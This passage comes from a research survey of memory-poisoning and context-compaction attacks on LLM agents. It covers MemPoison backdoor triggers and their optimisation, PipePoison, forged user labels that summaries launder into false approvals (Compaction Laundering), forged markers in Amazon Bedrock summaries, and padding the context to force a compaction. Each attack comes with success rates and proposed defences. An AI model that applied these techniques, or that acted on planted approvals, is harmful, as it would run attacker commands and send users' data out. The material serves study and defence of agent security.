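Testing both agents on one model makes them easier to compare but provides little evidence about agents that run on other models. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and Hermes with three other models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5. They combined each with the agents' own memory and with three external memory systems, and ran 310 cases on all 24 combinations. The malicious content remained in memory after 84.2% of attempts. In 50.3%, the agent later recalled it, acted on it and caused the specified harm, which the researchers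 verified in the affected service's records or in other output.

Other models therefore share GPT-OSS-120B's weakness. But the MemSecBench rates aren't limited to attackers who control only outside documents, because some cases give the agent the malicious content as a direct instruction. The later tasks also contain cues meant to prompt the agent to recall the memory.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the danger with a PDF from a supplier that describes a payment procedure valid only until 30 June. The agent stores the payment details as a supplier preference but leaves out the end date, which makes the temporary instruction permanent. In mid-July it pays an invoice into an account that is no longer in use.

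### Surviving a memory system that rewrites what it reads

Rewriting can also destroy an attack, because systems like Mem0 drop or reword much of the attacker's carefully arranged text. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed an attack to survive this rewriting.

Their attack is a backdoor. The planted entry should do nothing until a later query contains a short trigger phrase that the attacker has chosen. Memory systems tend to break such attacks in three ways:

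- The extractor drops the trigger because it looks like noise.
- It stores the trigger and the false content as two separate facts, so a query that finds one doesn't bring back the other.
- It rewords the trigger, which then no longer matches the phrase in the query.

Wang and colleagues have GPT-4 write a sentence in which the trigger and the false content depend on each other, so that the extractor treats them as one fact. They also make the trigger resemble the name of a person, place or organisation, because models usually copy names exactly when they summarise. A program that recognises names in text scores each version of the trigger.

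The trigger also has to make the right entry easy to find. Let $\tau$ be the trigger, $s_1,\dots,s_B$ a set of sample texts and $T(\tau,s_i)$ the sentence that joins the trigger to text $s_i$. $E$ is an embedding model on the attacker's own machine. The first quantity to minimise is

$$L_{\text{conc}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left\|E(T(\tau,s_i))-\mu_\tau\right\|^2$$

where $\mu_\tau$ is the average of those embeddings. A low value means that texts containing the trigger lie close together whatever else they say, so a query with the trigger lands near the planted entry. The second quantity keeps this cluster away from ordinary memories, which the attacker represents by $N$ typical points $c_1,\dots,c_N$:

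$$L_{\text{iso}}=\frac{1}{BN}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\ \delta-\left\|E(T(\tau,s_i))-c_n\right\|\right)$$

It adds a penalty whenever a text with the trigger comes within a distance $\delta$ of one of those points. An algorithm then changes the trigger one token at a time. It lists replacements that still look like part of a name and keeps the one with the lowest weighted sum of the two quantities.

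Wang and colleagues tested the attack on a personal, a medical and a financial assistant, each with 2,000 ordinary memories and one planted entry. The table shows how often the personal assistant gave the attacker's answer to a question containing the trigger. "Plain storage" means the system kept the text word for word.

| Attack | Plain storage | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False content without a trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
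| Trigger placed next to the content | 91% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentPoison | 72% | 31% | 2% | 2% |
| MINJA | 45% | 26% | 3% | 3% |
| MemPoison | 99% | 89% | 83% | 95% |

The older attacks worked reasonably well when text was stored unchanged, but mostly failed once a memory system rewrote it. Across all three assistants and three rewriting systems, MemPoison succeeded in 77% to 95% of cases, and no other attack exceeded 31%. The assistants' accuracy on ordinary questions stayed close to normal. With Mem0, removing the joining sentence reduced MemPoison's success rate to zero. Three-token triggers worked best, because the extractor often reworded longer ones and a single token was too weak to control the search.

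Mem0 stored the false content without a trigger in 97% of attempts but never returned it as the top result. This may not hold for false facts in general, because the test questions were not chosen to match the planted content. A false fact about hotel bookings would be more likely to rank first when someone asks about hotels.

The researchers also attacked Hermes through its ordinary chat interface, presenting a harmful medical recommendation as the user's preference. The attack always worked when Hermes ran on Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-r1 or Kimi-k2.5. It worked in 96% of attempts with GPT-4o, 84% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71% with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6.

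Claude usually declined to store the content, with a write success rate of only 20%. In a separate test, where a memory system did the writing and Claude only answered questions from what it retrieved, the attack rate was 88%. The choice of model can therefore matter much more when the model decides what to save than when it only reads what was saved. Wang and colleagues attribute Claude's refusals to its safety training. If they are right, Claude might store a false hotel preference more readily than bad medical advice.

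MemPoison is weaker evidence about outside documents than about memory systems, because in its main tests the planted text arrived as a turn in the conversation, as it might from a colleague who shares the assistant. Wang and colleagues argue that a web page or email could also deliver it, but they didn't measure this. Unlike someone planting an ordinary false fact, the attacker must also get the trigger into a later query, for example through a second document that the user asks the agent to summarise.

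### One text for writing, retrieval and use

An attacker can add words that match likely future questions so that the memory search finds the entry. But the added words may obscure the false claim and cause the memory system not to store it. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, measured this tradeoff with four earlier attacks on four memory systems. Tuning the text for retrieval lowered the average write success rate from 59.4% to 47.3%.

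Processing by the memory system can also make the attack text harder to retrieve. When the researchers put the text straight into the store, the search returned it for 93.1% of questions. After the memory system had processed the same text, the search returned the resulting entry for only 77.9%. Experiments that insert false entries directly will therefore tend to overstate how easily an agent finds them.

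Their own attack, PipePoison, tests each draft on the whole process. The attacker sets up copies of likely agents and fills their memory with 1,000 invented but ordinary entries on the chosen topic. Each draft then receives three scores between 0 and 1. The score $w$ measures how well the false claim survives writing, $r$ is 1 if the search returns the entry and 0 if it doesn't, and $u$ measures how far the entry moves the agent's answer towards the attacker's goal, compared with a run without it. From these come three losses:

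$$\ell_w=1-w,\qquad \ell_r=w(1-r),\qquad \ell_u=wr(1-u)$$

The attacker works on the stage with the largest loss. A language model revises the guidance for that stage only, then writes a new draft. Suppose a draft scores $w=0.3$ and $r=0$. The losses are 0.7 for writing, 0.3 for retrieval and 0 for use, so the attacker next works on getting the claim stored. If a later draft reaches $w=0.9$, $r=1$ and $u=0.4$, the losses become 0.1, 0 and 0.54, and the attacker turns to the agent's failure to follow the entry after finding it.

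Zang and colleagues ran 300 tasks on twelve combinations of three agent frameworks and four memory systems, with GPT-5.4 as the model. The victim's memory held 1,000 ordinary entries, including the correct answers, and the planted text arrived as a tool result. They compared PipePoison with six earlier attacks. Two of these, MINJA and ER-MIA, normally require the attacker to send messages, so they adapted both to work through outside content. The other four, Zombie Agents, Sleeper, MemMorph and GhostWriter, already do.

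| Attack | Stored with the false claim intact | Entry among the top five results | Agent followed the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zombie Agents | 23.1% | 61.4% | 18.7% |
| ER-MIA | 38.0% | 71.2% | 29.0% |
| GhostWriter | 41.8% | 75.8% | 32.0% |
| Sleeper | 40.6% | 80.5% | 35.7% |
| MINJA | 58.3% | 87.6% | 48.2% |
| MemMorph | 63.0% | 85.8% | 54.3% |
| PipePoison | 76.1% | 94.2% | 73.4% |

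These columns can't be multiplied like the MPBench rates, because the last column already covers the whole attack and the middle column counts any entry derived from the attacker's text, even one that no longer contains the false claim. Without an attack, the agents met the attacker's goal in only 0.35% of cases. The low rate for Zombie Agents comes from a reduced version, because Zang and colleagues left out the parts that steal data and spread the attack.

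These results came from copies that matched the victim's system. A real attacker often won't know which system will read the page, so PipePoison can also test each draft on three different copies and give more weight to the copies and stages where the draft does worst. Texts optimised this way achieved the attacker's goal in 63% to 64% of cases when the victim's framework and memory system had not been used in the optimisation, 73% to 74% when the language model and embedding model had not been used, and 58% to 64% when none of the four had been used.

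Further optimisation helped only when the attacker knew the system. A stricter standard for accepting a draft raised the success rate on a matching system from 73% to 91%. On unfamiliar systems, it reduced the rate from 67–69% to 46–58%, because the text fitted the attacker's copies too closely.

As the tool result grew from one item to ten, the write success rate fell from 75–83% to 52–61%, and the final rate fell to about half. Returning one memory per search instead of five cut the final rate to 34–39%. Tripling the number of ordinary memories to 3,000 had less effect, leaving the rate at 59–69%.

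PipePoison's rates are far higher than MPBench's on OpenClaw, but the agents had to do different things in the two studies. PipePoison's system could retrieve five memories for each question, whereas OpenClaw has to decide to search. In one of PipePoison's example tasks, the attacker only wants the agent to remember the wrong budget for a family celebration. A model may repeat a wrong budget more readily than it would send someone's password to an unfamiliar site.

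How much optimisation helps an attack also depends on the memory system. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems, including Mem0, A-Mem and Letta, by planting text in a single tool result and then having the agent carry on with a series of ordinary tasks. All five were vulnerable. When a language model revised the text using a description of the target memory system and feedback from trial runs, attack success rose by about 2% for the least affected system and 31% for the most affected.

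## How a context summary can turn outside text into a user's instruction

Most of the attacks described so far rely on a memory feature that saves entries for later sessions. A coding agent without this feature still writes a kind of memory whenever it compacts a long conversation into a summary, and anyone who can influence that summary can influence what the agent does next.

Few people who run long jobs can avoid context summarization, or compaction. Pi, an open-source coding agent, compacts automatically unless the user turns this off. The standard agent in Inspect, a testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also has compaction built in. *Context Compaction Research* (badlogic, 2025), written by pi's developer, surveyed four coding agents and found that only Amp had no automatic compaction. But Amp users can have a model select relevant information to carry into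 a new conversation, which gives an attacker a similar opening.

A memory system can skip saving something, but a summariser has to process everything in the part of the conversation it replaces, including any web pages and files the agent has read.

### How a harness loses track of who said what

While an agent works, the harness stores the conversation as a list of messages. Each message has text and a separate field for its role, which is user, assistant (the model itself) or tool. The harness sets the role, so nothing written on a web page can change it.

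Some harnesses discard this structure just before they summarise. Pi joins the messages into one text and labels each with its source. According to Pi's *Compaction Reference*, this is meant to keep the summariser from treating the messages as a conversation to continue. But the labels are then ordinary text, and a web page can contain the same text.

In *Compaction Laundering*, Arshan Dabirsiaghi of the security company Pixee shows how an attacker can use this by publishing a setup guide with a line that starts with the user's label and says the user has already approved a certain command. After the joining step, which Dabirsiaghi calls flattening, that line looks exactly like one the user typed.

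No summariser can reverse this. Write a message as $(r, x)$, where $r$ is the role and $x$ the text, and let $\ell(r)$ be the label for that role. Flattening, $F$, puts each label before its text and joins the results. If a tool returns a text made up of $x$, the user's label and a false statement $y$, then

$$F\big[(\text{tool},\ x\,\ell(\text{user})\,y)\big]=\ell(\text{tool})\,x\,\ell(\text{user})\,y=F\big[(\text{tool},\ x),\ (\text{user},\ y)\big]$$

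A single tool message produces the same string as a tool message followed by a real user message. A summariser may detect that the content is odd, but the string no longer contains the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

Pi's summaries have a heading for constraints and preferences, under which the model lists requirements the user mentioned. The prompts badlogic collected from Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode also instruct the model to record the user's requests, constraints or preferences. A summariser that follows such a prompt faithfully will therefore record the false approval. The harness then puts the summary into the new context as a user message.

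Harnesses can make this kind of mistake outside compaction too. *When Context Gets Root* (Vaughan, 2026) cites He and colleagues' general term for it, "instruction privilege escalation", which covers any case in which a harness presents text at a higher level of authority than its source had. For example, OpenClaw could present output from background processes as trusted system events, according to *OpenClaw*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities.

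### Nine harnesses, one false approval

For each of nine harnesses, Dabirsiaghi placed the same false approval in a tool's output and reproduced how the harness passes a conversation to its summariser, using the harness's own compaction prompt. Each harness had 15 runs, five with each of three models. A language model judged whether each summary recorded the approval as the user's own standing instruction. A second model, from a different family, checked 18 of these judgements and agreed with all of them.

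| Harness | What the summariser receives | Approval attributed to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Pi | One flattened text | 15 of 15 |
| OpenCode | One flattened text | 15 of 15 |
| Aider | One flattened text | 15 of 15 |
| OpenHands | One flattened text | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | One flattened text | 13 of 15 |
| Codex | Messages with roles | 0 of 15 |
| Gemini CLI | Messages with roles | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen Code | Messages with roles | 0 of 15 |
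| Continue | Messages with roles | 0 of 15 |

The five harnesses that flattened roles therefore had rates of 87% to 100%, and the four that kept roles had rates of 0%. Without the planted line, none of the nine produced a summary that recorded an approval.

Codex and Continue kept the roles, but the planted text often survived in their summaries. It appeared as a statement from a document, and several summaries flagged it as a possible injection.

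*Compaction Laundering* attributes the whole difference to flattening. But the nine harnesses don't all use the same compaction prompt, so the wording could also have had some effect. Gemini CLI allows a better comparison, because Dabirsiaghi also tried its prompt on a flattened conversation, which the real product never produces. The summaries attributed planted text to the user in 46% of runs with an Anthropic model, 62% with an OpenAI model and 60% with a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The two experiments weren't identical, but the contrast with 0 of 15 suggests that flattening matters far more than the prompt.

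These rates apply only to text that reaches the summariser. OpenCode removes old tool output before it compacts, but the experiment probably bypassed that step because it called the summariser directly. Pi cuts every tool result to 2,000 characters before summarising, so an attacker would have to put the false line near the top of a page.

### The effect of the forged label

A more direct test compared the same planted words with and without the user's label in front of them. The table shows how often the summary attributed the planted words to the user, for Anthropic and OpenAI models combined. All four rows are for flattened conversations.

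| Compaction prompt | With the forged label | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pi | 87% | 6% |
| Gemini CLI, without its rule against injections | 79% | 28% |
| Gemini CLI, with its rule | 69% | 3% |
| Gemini CLI, with a rule about attribution that Dabirsiaghi wrote | 74% | 0% |

On pi, the label accounts for nearly all of the effect. The rules in Gemini CLI's prompt worked well against the plain words but poorly against the label. A summariser can refuse to follow instructions in the history and still list a false approval as something the user said.

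Models from three companies showed this weakness at similar rates in a larger set of runs on pi, with 69% for Anthropic, 68% for OpenAI and 67% for Zhipu. These rates are lower than the 87% in the table, probably because this set mixed planted text with and without the label.

Further compaction didn't remove the planted text either. Dabirsiaghi summarised 54 conversations five times in a row, and whatever had entered the first summary was still in the fifth. On pi, the share attributed to the user stayed at 67% throughout.

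### Whether agents obey the false instruction

A false line in a summary does harm only if the agent acts on it. Dabirsiaghi first tested whether an agent would act on a false constraint, an instruction to leave a certain directory alone. A fresh agent received the summary and a task that required editing a file in that directory, then wrote a plan.

98% of the plans avoided the file when the real user had stated the constraint, compared with 92% when it came from tool output and only 6% when nobody had stated it. Each figure comes from 48 plans. In one case, the agent listed files it would normally edit and redesigned its solution to leave them alone.

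An attacker could use the same method to keep a reviewing agent away from a file that contains a backdoor. But the experiment measured only the plans, and no agent carried one out. It also combined pi with flattened versions of Codex and Gemini CLI, so the 92% doesn't describe those two products as people use them.

The next experiments let an agent run commands in an isolated container. The planted line claimed that the user had approved a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. In conversations of about 26,000 tokens, the agent ran the command in all 5 runs with a false approval, all 5 with a real one and none of the 5 without any approval. In much longer conversations, the rates for real and false approvals fell together. The agent seems to have become more cautious about the command itself without detecting that the approval was false.

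The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's project. With pi's summariser, the agent ran the command in 3 of 3 runs when the line was in the project's own documentation, 3 of 3 when it was in the documentation of a software package the project used, and 1 of 3 when it was on a web page. On each of the other four flattening harnesses, the agent ran the command in 1 to 4 of 5 runs, although Dabirsiaghi had first made sure that the false approval was in the summary.

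In most of these experiments, Dabirsiaghi wrote the conversations, called the summariser directly and gave the result to a simple agent that could run any command without asking for permission. Pi also runs commands without asking by default. Codex normally runs them in a sandbox without network access, which would have blocked this download.

Claude Opus 5 refused to summarise 10 of 18 conversations that contained openly malicious text, which stopped the attack, while the OpenAI and Zhipu models refused none. As a result, all the experiments in which an agent ran commands used OpenAI models. A refusal protects the user from the false approval, but it leaves a long session without the summary it needs to continue. A false constraint that looked like an ordinary preference might not trigger a refusal.

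### The live test on pi

Dabirsiaghi also ran the whole attack on version 0.79.0 of pi, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. A scripted user asked pi to find out why a project's tests were failing and to fetch the project's recommended setup guide. In the poisoned runs, the guide had one extra line containing the false approval. The clean runs used the same messages and the same guide without that line.

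In the run the paper describes in detail, pi read the setup script and declined to run it. The user made a few more ordinary requests, started compaction by hand and then asked what came next. The summary kept pi's concerns, such as the script's unencrypted download, but also listed the command as approved. Two seconds after the user's question, pi ran the command. In the matching clean run, pi asked for approval.

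A run counted as a success only if pi refused the command before compaction, ran it afterwards and so contacted the attacker's server. This happened in 3 of 6 poisoned runs and 0 of 5 clean ones. Dabirsiaghi excluded a sixth clean run, in which pi ran the command before any compaction.

These numbers are too small to settle the matter. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this unlikely if the extra line had no effect. With three successes among eleven runs, the two splits that count are all three in the poisoned runs, as happened, and all three in the clean runs:

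$$p=\frac{\binom{6}{3}+\binom{5}{3}}{\binom{11}{3}}=\frac{20+10}{165}\approx 0.18$$

The p-value of 0.18 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so this result could easily be chance. Even 0.18 may be too low, because Dabirsiaghi tried several messages after compaction and the reported counts come from the one that separated the two groups most clearly. When the user only acknowledged the summary, pi did not run the command in any of the three poisoned runs, although two of the summaries contained the false approval. When the user urged pi to finish that night, it ran the command in both poisoned and clean runs.

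The paper also gives inconsistent accounts of the three successes. It reports that all three summaries listed the false approval, but also that one didn't explicitly attribute any approval to the user. If the second account is right, only two of the successes clearly follow the proposed mechanism.

By default, pi leaves the most recent 20,000 tokens out of the summary. The detailed session had only about 16,000, so Dabirsiaghi lowered that setting to make compaction happen earlier than it normally would. A longer session would reach compaction without the change, but it would also contain more real work for the summary to cover.

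The harm in these runs was mild because the script only reported to the attacker's server that it had run. When Dabirsiaghi tried a script that stole login details, pi never ran it, even with a false approval in the summary. In one case, pi referred to the approval as a fact but still refused. An attacker might avoid such refusals by starting with a harmless-looking script and doing damage once it is running.

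The live test shows that every step can happen in a real product. The evidence that the false line causes the behaviour comes mainly from the staged runs, where agents often ran the command when they had the line and never ran it when they didn't.

### Keeping the roles or checking the summary

The most direct remedy is to keep each message's role when passing the conversation to the summariser, as Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue do. According to badlogic, Codex also tells the model that another language model wrote the summary, and keeps up to 20,000 tokens of recent user messages alongside the summary. The model can then compare at least some of the summary with the user's own words.

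A harness that flattens could instead escape the labels, altering any label inside a tool's output so that it no longer looks like the harness's own. Dabirsiaghi recommends this as a small code change but didn't test it as a patch. The expected benefit is inferred from the runs without a label, where pi's rate was 6%. Gemini CLI's prompt without its rule had a rate of 28%, which suggests that some prompts would still let a fair amount through.

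Neither change helps if the model repeats the planted text in its own message before compaction. Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source on 31 March, and Zhou (2026), of the security company Straiker, describes this route in *Claude Code Source Leak*. Zhou found that the compaction prompt includes instructions to pay special attention to user feedback and to include all user messages that are not tool results. The model could repeat an instruction from a file in one of its own messages, and the summariser could then record it as user feedback. After compaction, the harness also sends the model an instruction to continue without asking the user further questions.

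Zhou didn't run the attack, and the prompt's wording is a reason to doubt that it would work. The prompt tells the summariser to leave out tool results, so the summariser must have some way to recognise them. Claude Code may therefore be closer to the harnesses that keep roles, though it wasn't among Dabirsiaghi's nine harnesses. Zhou's analysis is better evidence of what an attacker might try than of how often it would work.

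Dabirsiaghi's other remedy checks the summary after the model has written it. The harness still has the user's real messages, so a program can compare them with every claim the summary attributes to the user. Requiring an exact match rejected between 72% and 100% of legitimate claims, because summaries paraphrase. The better version measures whether a claim is closer to the untrusted text than to anything the user wrote. If so, the program keeps the claim but marks its source as unknown.

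A stricter setting catches more false attributions but also mislabels more of what the user really wrote. The table lists the settings from loosest to strictest.

| Legitimate claims wrongly marked as unknown | False attributions caught |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56% |
| 1% | 70% |
| 2% | 77% |
| 6% | 80% |
| 9% | 82% |

Dabirsiaghi recommends the middle setting. Gemini CLI's rule, tested on flattened conversations, prevented only about 13% of false attributions with the Anthropic model and 25% with the OpenAI one. But the rate for legitimate claims comes from 324 claims in four clean sessions, and real work may include more cases in which a user's wish closely resembles a document. Dabirsiaghi also expects that an attacker who knew about the check could often defeat it by imitating the user's wording.

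Dabirsiaghi reported the fault to the developers of all five flattening harnesses. Pi's documentation still describes the labelled text and mentions no escaping.

### A session summary on Amazon Bedrock Agents

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had already shown a similar attack in 2025, on a summary saved for later sessions. *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes the group's attack on a travel assistant it had built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a developer service. When memory is on, Bedrock has a model summarise each session as it ends. Bedrock can keep the summary for up to 365 days, and adds it to the system instructions of the user's later sessions.

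The attacker in this demonstration controlled only a web page and persuaded the user to give the assistant the page's address. Bedrock's summarising prompt contains the whole conversation as text between an opening and a closing marker. The page's contents appear there as a tool result, which is the only part the attacker could write.

The planted text began with a forged closing marker, so the instructions after it appeared to be part of the summarising prompt rather than the conversation. After the instructions, the text had a forged opening marker and an invented exchange between the user and the assistant that repeated them. The model copied the instructions into the summary under a separate heading, and Bedrock saved them with the rest of the summary.

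The user saw nothing unusual in the first session, because the planted text was aimed at the summariser and was unrelated to the question. Several days later, the user returned to book a trip. The assistant made the booking and also sent its details, hidden in the address of a web request, to the attacker's server.

Pi and Bedrock are both vulnerable because they mark the parts of a conversation with ordinary characters that outside text can contain. On Bedrock, the forged markers make outside text look like instructions to the summariser, and the attack works only if the summariser follows them. On pi, the summariser only needs to report accurately what appears to be a user's message. A filter that looks for hidden commands should therefore have a better chance of catching the Bedrock attack than the pi attack, which can be a plain statement that the user has approved something.

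Unit 42 describes one successful demonstration and gives no success rate. The assistant used Amazon's Nova Premier model and the default prompts, with Bedrock's optional filter, Guardrails, switched off. Amazon replied that Guardrails, with its policy against prompt attacks, protects effectively. Unit 42 agrees that Guardrails can stop this attack but doesn't report testing it. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells its own filter.

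## Timing injected content to the context reset

A planted line gets into a summary only if compaction happens while the line is still in the context. In the live test on pi, the user started compaction by hand, and on Bedrock the end of the session triggered it. An attacker could instead add enough text to cause a compaction, or place the line shortly before one that would happen anyway. If the harness truncates old text without summarising it, neither method helps for long, and the attacker has to get the line into the context again.

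### Filling the context to cause a compaction

Suppose a harness starts compaction at 80,000 tokens and a session already holds 65,000. The agent then opens a 16,000-token document from an attacker:

$$65{,}000+16{,}000=81{,}000>80{,}000$$

The injected document pushes the context past the compaction threshold and is also the newest text to summarise. Dash and colleagues call this weakness a manipulable compaction trigger. Outside material uses up tokens, so its writer has some control over when compaction happens and can choose a length that triggers it while the planted text is still in the context.

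This example starts from a lucky position. The same document would have had no such effect at 40,000 tokens, and an outsider can't see how full a session is. If the session were equally likely to hold any amount between 10,000 tokens, just after a compaction, and 80,000, the chance of crossing the threshold would be

$$\frac{16{,}000}{80{,}000-10{,}000}\approx 0.23$$

A 70,000-token document would always cross the compaction threshold, but an agent might read only part of something that long. Dash and colleagues assume that the attacker can work out the right length from a product's public limits, though harnesses often compact earlier than those limits suggest.

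Crossing the threshold also doesn't guarantee that the summariser receives the planted line. By default, pi leaves the newest 20,000 tokens out of the summary, so it would keep this whole document word for word and summarise only what came before it. The line couldn't reach the summariser until the next compaction. OpenHands cuts each event to 500 characters before summarising, so a line further down the document would never reach the summary.

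Hermes is an easier target, because its limit of 2,200 characters is only about 400 words.

### What researchers have tested so far

An attacker would benefit from forcing a compaction because most sessions never have one. But none of the main studies of compaction attacks shows an outsider using a document to cause a compaction and then benefiting from it.

In MPBench, the test cases for compaction poisoning differ from the others in how often they repeat a claim. Dash and colleagues didn't compare long and short documents containing the same claim, so their results can't show how much length contributed. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) describes using bulk text to force a compaction that removes a rule, but its benchmark runs compaction whether or not the bulk text is present. *Compaction Laundering* mostly calls the summariser directly and leaves out attackers who force older text out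 of the context.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test. The researchers study security programs that read the user's latest request to decide what an agent may do. In 20 live Claude Code sessions with simulated banking tools, they planted an instruction that named an attacker's account. Every session compacted automatically twice, and the summary kept the account number in 19 of them. However, the researchers' own tool filled the context, so the attacker's text didn't cause the compaction.

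Those summaries recorded the account as part of an instruction that the agent had declined, and the permissions derived from them left the account out. The attack worked better when the account appeared as plain data. In another test on Claude Code, a landlord's notice listed the attacker's account as the rent account. Every summary that kept the account also described it as the rent account, without a warning. In 4 of 5 sessions, the permissions derived from the summary would have let the agent send the rent to the attacker's account.

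Automatic compaction may also help an attacker. On pi, the outcome depended on what the user typed next, but every compaction record in the live Claude Code sessions contained an instruction for the agent to continue without asking further questions.

*In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) tested long web pages meant to push earlier instructions out of the agent's context. These attacks became effective once the page filled more than 60–70% of the context window. This supports the idea that outsiders can use the length of their text to attack an agent, but it doesn't show whether that text would get into a summary.

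A direct test would put the same planted line in documents of different lengths and have an unmodified agent read them during ordinary work. It would measure how often compaction followed, how often the summary kept the line, and how often the agent acted on it.

### Placing a line near the end of the conversation

An attacker who can't cause a compaction might still arrange for the agent to read injected text shortly before one, but the text's position in the conversation doesn't seem to affect whether the summary keeps it. Dabirsiaghi put the same false approval 10%, 50% or 90% of the way through a conversation of about 130,000 tokens. At each position, pi's summariser recorded it as the user's own approval in 3 of 3 runs. Codex's summaries also kept the text every time, but attributed it to a document.

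Fei and colleagues found much the same when they added harmless tool output before or after a planted item. With Claude Code's default prompt, the summary included the attacker's account about as often as it did without the added output, or more often.

Position may matter more for what the agent does next. In a second experiment, Dabirsiaghi kept the conversation at about 260,000 tokens and changed only the design of the false approval. The "framed" versions used wording that matched the summariser's instructions to preserve constraints, decisions and exact commands. An agent that could run commands then received the summary, and a language model rated how prominent the approval was in each summary, from 1 to 5.

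| False approval | Average prominence | Agent ran the command |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, 75% of the way through | 3.5 | 2 of 5 |
| One copy at the end | 4.8 | 4 of 5 |
| Four copies across the conversation | 2.8 | 0 of 5 |
| Framed copy, 75% of the way through | 4.5 | 2 of 5 |
| Framed copy at the end | 4.8 | 3 of 5 |
| Framed, repeated and at the end | 3.8 | 2 of 5 |

All the summaries recorded the approval as coming from the user. With a single copy of the line moved to the end, the agent ran the command in 4 of 5 runs, up from 2 of 5. Dabirsiaghi attributes this to summarisers preserving recent turns in more detail, so that a line near the end is weakened less.

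Five runs per design are too few to establish this. Across the two single-copy designs, the agent ran the command in six of ten runs, and Fisher's exact test gives

$$p=\frac{\binom{5}{1}\binom{5}{5}+\binom{5}{2}\binom{5}{4}+\binom{5}{4}\binom{5}{2}+\binom{5}{5}\binom{5}{1}}{\binom{10}{6}}=\frac{110}{210}\approx 0.52$$

A difference this large would therefore appear about half the time by chance. Combining the designs gives only slightly stronger evidence. The agent ran the command in 9 of 15 runs when the design put the line at the end and in 4 of 15 otherwise, which gives a p-value of about 0.14.

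The prominence ratings are also limited as evidence because the same model, GPT-5.6 Terra, wrote the summaries, rated them and acted on them. Framing the copy at the 75% mark raised its prominence from 3.5 to 4.5, but the agent ran the command no more often, so prominence doesn't fully explain the agent's behaviour.

The live test on pi also included a late copy. In the run that the paper describes in detail, pi saved its own version of the setup guide, which didn't include the false approval. Then, less than half a minute before compaction, the scripted user asked pi to fetch the guide again because the saved notes might be out of date. The second fetch put the false approval back among the newest text.

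Dabirsiaghi suggests that an attacker could encourage this second fetch by hinting that saved copies go stale, and says that re-fetching made the live attack work reliably. But the clean runs also included the second fetch, so comparing them with the poisoned runs measures the effect of the injected line, not of its timing. Measuring the effect of timing would require poisoned runs with and without the second fetch.

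### Why longer conversations weaken the attack

Conversation length had a clearer effect. Dabirsiaghi placed one false approval at the same relative depth in conversations of different lengths and ran them through pi's summariser. The prominence ratings and the agent's actions come from separate sets of runs.

| Conversation size | Average prominence | Agent ran the command |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,400 tokens | 5.0 | 5 of 5 |
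| About 26,000 tokens | 5.0 | 5 of 5 |
| About 112,000 tokens | 4.2 | 2 of 5 |
| About 263,000 tokens | 3.0 | 2 of 5 |

In every run, the summary attributed the injected approval to the user, including all 3 runs at about 908,000 tokens, near the model's input limit. But in longer conversations, the approval was one line among many, and the agent more often investigated before acting, as it also did with genuine approvals.

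The agent ran the command in all ten runs with the two shorter conversations and in four of the ten with the two longer ones. The difference has a p-value of about 0.01, although this grouping was chosen after the results were known. This is better evidence than the placement experiment provides, but it covers only one model and one command.

An attacker can add text to make a compaction more likely, but this also gives the summariser more material to compress. The compaction threshold limits how much material there is, because the context can't grow far beyond it. An attacker would probably do best against an agent that compacts early. Typical default thresholds, between 150,000 and 245,000 tokens, fall in the range where the agent ran the command in 2 of 5 runs.

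The result depends on how much text reaches the summariser, which can be much less than the session contains. OpenHands' limit of 500 characters per event reduced a session of about 300,000 tokens to about 63,000, and the agent ran the command in 4 of 5 runs. OpenCode and Cline passed on about 185,000 tokens and Aider about 300,000, and the agent ran the command in only 1 of 5 runs with each.

Cutting tool output before the summary can therefore help or hurt an attacker. It may remove the planted line, but if the line survives, it makes up more of the text being summarised. The harnesses also use different summarising prompts, so length may not explain the whole difference.

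### When repetition helps

MPBench uses repetition to get a claim into memory. In Dabirsiaghi's test, an approval repeated four times appeared in all five summaries, but the agent never ran the command after reading them. These results are compatible because a claim can be in memory without the agent acting on it. A single copy of the approval had also reached every summary, so repetition could not make it more likely to be included.

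The two studies also repeated the injected claim differently. MPBench spreads three or more reworded versions across a document so that no single one stands out. Dabirsiaghi planted the same line four times and suggests that the summariser treated it as boilerplate and compressed it into something less noticeable. Rewording might avoid this, but neither study compared reworded copies with identical ones.

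The evidence that repetition backfires is weak. The difference between 0 of 5 and 2 of 5 has a p-value of about 0.44. The difference between the four copies (0 of 5) and the single copy at the end (4 of 5) has a p-value of about 0.048, just below the usual threshold. But this is the widest gap among the fifteen possible pairs in the table, and with that many pairs, one will often look unusual by chance.

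MPBench doesn't show how much repetition helps with storage either, because it has no matching cases with a single copy. Repetition seems most likely to help when a memory system stores content selectively and might leave out a claim that appears only once. An attacker has little reason to repeat an instruction if the summariser already records anything that resembles one from the user.

### When the agent has already refused

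In the live test, pi's refusal to run the setup script remained in the summary about half the time, recorded as a reason not to run the script.

Dabirsiaghi then tested whether an attacker could overcome a recorded refusal. The researcher wrote conversations of about 112,000 tokens in which the agent examined the script, listed its faults and refused to run it. The planted text appeared near the end, in one of four forms:

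- a false approval from the user
- invented reasoning in which the agent concluded that the script was safe
- both of these together
- a fuller forgery that added a false tool result confirming the script's integrity

Two models were tested, each with five runs for each form of planted text and five runs without any. The agent ran the command in 1 of 50 runs, but 1 of 40 is the fairer figure for the attack because ten runs contained no planted text.

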